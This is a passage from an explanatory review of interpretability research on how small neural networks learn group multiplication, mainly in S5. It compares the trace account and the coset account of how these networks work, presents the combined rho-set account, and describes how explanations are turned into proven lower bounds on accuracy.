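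For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. Over 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. With so many subgroups to choose from, that is a weak threshold, but for the vast majority the remaining variation within cosets was below a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

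They disputed two of the earlier claims. Except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers, they found no lookup table of matrices in the input or output weights and no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. They accepted that logits correlate with traces and that weights concentrate on irreps, but attributed both to cosets. They also reported results that the matrix account does not predict. For example, the average correlation between output weights was 81.4% for neurons attached to the same coset but −0.2% for neurons attached only to related subgroups, even though those neurons often shared an irrep.

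Part of the disagreement over the lookup table may be about what counts as finding a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues looked for weighted sums of a layer's neurons that recover the matrix's entries. Such sums can exist even if no single neuron stores an entry, just as a probe can recover a property that the network never computes in that form.

### Evidence that fitted both accounts

The correlation between logits and traces could not have decided between the accounts, because counting shared cosets gives nearly the same scores. Two permutations share one of the cosets described above whenever they move the same object to the same position. For $ab=231$, the counts are:

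| Candidate $c$ | Objects that $c$ and $ab$ move to the same place | Trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 3 | 2 |
| 213, 132 or 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 or 312 | 0 | −1 |

The number of shared cosets is always the trace of the standard irrep plus one. Adding a constant to every logit does not change a network's answer, so a network that counts shared cosets would behave identically to one that computes traces. Ablations can't distinguish the two accounts either, because the same weights carry both the cosets and the irreps, and removing them ruins performance under either account.

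Stander and colleagues designed interventions to test details of the coset mechanism, such as the role of sums near zero, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so there are no useful cosets.

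| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input vectors | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

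Every intervention had an effect in the same direction, so passing these tests is only weak evidence for the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues found it particularly striking that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues explain this more simply. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=(x+|x|)/2$ and the $x/2$ parts cancel across neurons, the replacement roughly doubles the activations, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

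### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices act on a small set of vectors by permuting them. They call this a $\rho$-set. In the three-object example, the $\rho$-set consists of the triangle's corners, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, $v_i$ and $v_j$, and a direction $u$ that all the neurons in the circuit share:

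$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v_i\cdot\rho(a)u-u\cdot\rho(b)v_j\big],\qquad \text{output weight } -v_i\cdot\rho(c)v_j.$$

The coset neuron in the table above has this form. If the corners have length 1 and the dot products of $u$ with $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are 2, 0 and −2, the formula with $i=3$ and $j=1$ gives the table's values. The output weight is −1 for permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 3 and $+\tfrac12$ for the others, so when the neuron fires, it penalizes the candidates it should.

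A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the nine pairs of corners. Their contributions add up to a score for each candidate answer $c$. The score depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which leaves every corner in place exactly when $c=ab$. In this example, the correct answer scores 4, two of the other candidates score 1, and three score −2. The correct answer therefore scores 3 more than the next best candidates on all 36 inputs.

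These scores are not traces. The three candidates with a trace of 0 get 1, 1 and −2. But the scores and the traces correlate at 0.89, so a test based on correlation would still favour the matrix account. In general, the circuit's score is

$$\big\langle \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1}),\,Z\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and $Z$ is a fixed matrix that depends on $u$ and the $\rho$-set. The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues is the case where $Z$ is the identity matrix. The 15% of logit variance that traces left unexplained could include differences of this kind. Removing that part didn't change the loss, so the original ablation gave no reason to investigate it.

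Each earlier team had correctly described individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input values come from a $\rho$-set in this way exactly when they are built from one irrep and constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. For example, adding 1 to the values 2, 0 and −2 gives 3, 1 and −1, which are still constant on cosets. But their average isn't zero, so they include the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every group element. The coset account doesn't explain why networks would avoid such mixtures. It also doesn't specify how large the sum should be when it isn't zero, and it omits the output biases, which turned out to be large. The matrix account doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

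The combined account also explains why the networks preferred some irreps. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard irrep has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. For that irrep's product with the sign, the set has 10 vectors and the circuit needs at least 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the irreps of $S_5$, the smaller this set is, the more often the original networks had learned the irrep. The six-dimensional irrep, which none of those 50 runs learned, would need 400 neurons.

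### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues checked their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but a good explanation should give a bound close to it with less computation, because it describes regularities that make most of the checks unnecessary.

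For the $\rho$-set account, the program works as follows:

1. Label each neuron with its irrep and vectors, and build an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which the idealized network's correct answer beats every other. The margin is the same for all inputs, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in a way that would reduce this margin.
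4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

In the three-object example, the margin is 3. If the deviations can reduce it by at most 2 on some input, the real network must answer that input correctly. If they could reduce it by 4, the program can't guarantee a correct answer, though the network may well give one. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the bound without ever producing a false guarantee.

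Wu and colleagues ran this on their 100 networks trained on $S_5$, and wrote a second program based on cosets.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| $\rho$-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| $\rho$-sets, the 55% with no known deviation | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account. In some, the direction $u$ varied between neurons, and in others, pairs of vectors were missing. Networks with a varying $u$ tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. All of these networks still showed both irreps and cosets, so they would have counted as explained under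 the earlier tests.

The guarantee mainly helped reveal incomplete explanations. A correlation or an ablation can support an explanation that is correct only about the general pattern, but the bound falls to zero if the unexplained details could change the answers. Wu and colleagues say they discovered that some networks were still unexplained when they failed to obtain useful bounds for them.

A bound of zero is much weaker evidence than a high one, because the coset program uses the worst case for everything the coset account leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They do not describe a separate program for the matrix account, which does not specify the ReLU step that such a program would have to check. The time saving is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.75 seconds exclude the search for labels.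 They ran that search several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

The results were less complete on other groups. Of 100 networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% deviated from the account, as did 48% of those trained on permutations of four objects. Bounds on the loss, which also measures confidence, were not useful even for $S_5$. Useful bounds would be harder to prove for larger models. Gross and colleagues, who tested the method on small transformers that find the largest number in a list, identify the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a key obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any mechanistic explanation, and notes that a tighter bound usually requires a longer proof.

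### Work since the combined account

Later studies have extended the combined account more than they have disputed it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training drives each neuron to a single irrep, and that the neuron's values take the form $p\cdot\rho(g)q$ for two fixed vectors $p$ and $q$. Both features match what Wu and colleagues observed. The proof covers networks that use a squaring activation instead of ReLU, are trained on the whole multiplication table, and start with very small outputs.

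Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, use neurons of the same form in networks that multiply several elements in a row. They credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the earlier accounts and call this form essentially equivalent to $\rho$-sets. This slightly overstates the equivalence, because the form alone doesn't produce useful cosets. If $q$ is a corner of the triangle, the six permutations move it to only three places, and the neuron can't distinguish permutations that move it to the same place. They move a typical point elsewhere to six different places, so the neuron would respond differently to every permutation. The proofs therefore support the irrep part of the combined account more than the coset part.

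*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a rival way to unify the results, based on cosets. It argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that behave roughly like cosets even where no exact ones exist. If so, the networks trained on addition modulo 53 may have responded to the interventions like the $S_5$ networks because the two mechanisms are related. The interventions still could not establish the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues described.

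Other studies use both descriptions. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) removed irreps from networks trained on $S_5$ and used cosets to predict how many answers the networks would still get right. With only the sign and trivial irreps remaining, a network can tell whether the product is even or odd, which narrows the answer to one coset of 60 permutations. In every training run, the number of correct answers exactly matched the prediction for a network that can't distinguish between those 60. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studied networks that follow a running product of even permutations of five objects. When two internal states belonged to the same right coset, the network's later outputs agreed at least 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 1.2% for states from different cosets. The study also derives the arrangement of five evenly spaced vectors that Wu and colleagues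 had found for the standard irrep.

The matrix account is also still in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) applies it to multiplication modulo $n$, which is not a group because some numbers, such as zero, have no inverse. The study divides the inputs into parts that each behave like a group, and finds that the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, applied within each part, explains a substantial fraction of the network's logits. The same kind of evidence supported the matrix account of the original networks, so it doesn't show whether the new networks compute traces or something closely correlated with them.
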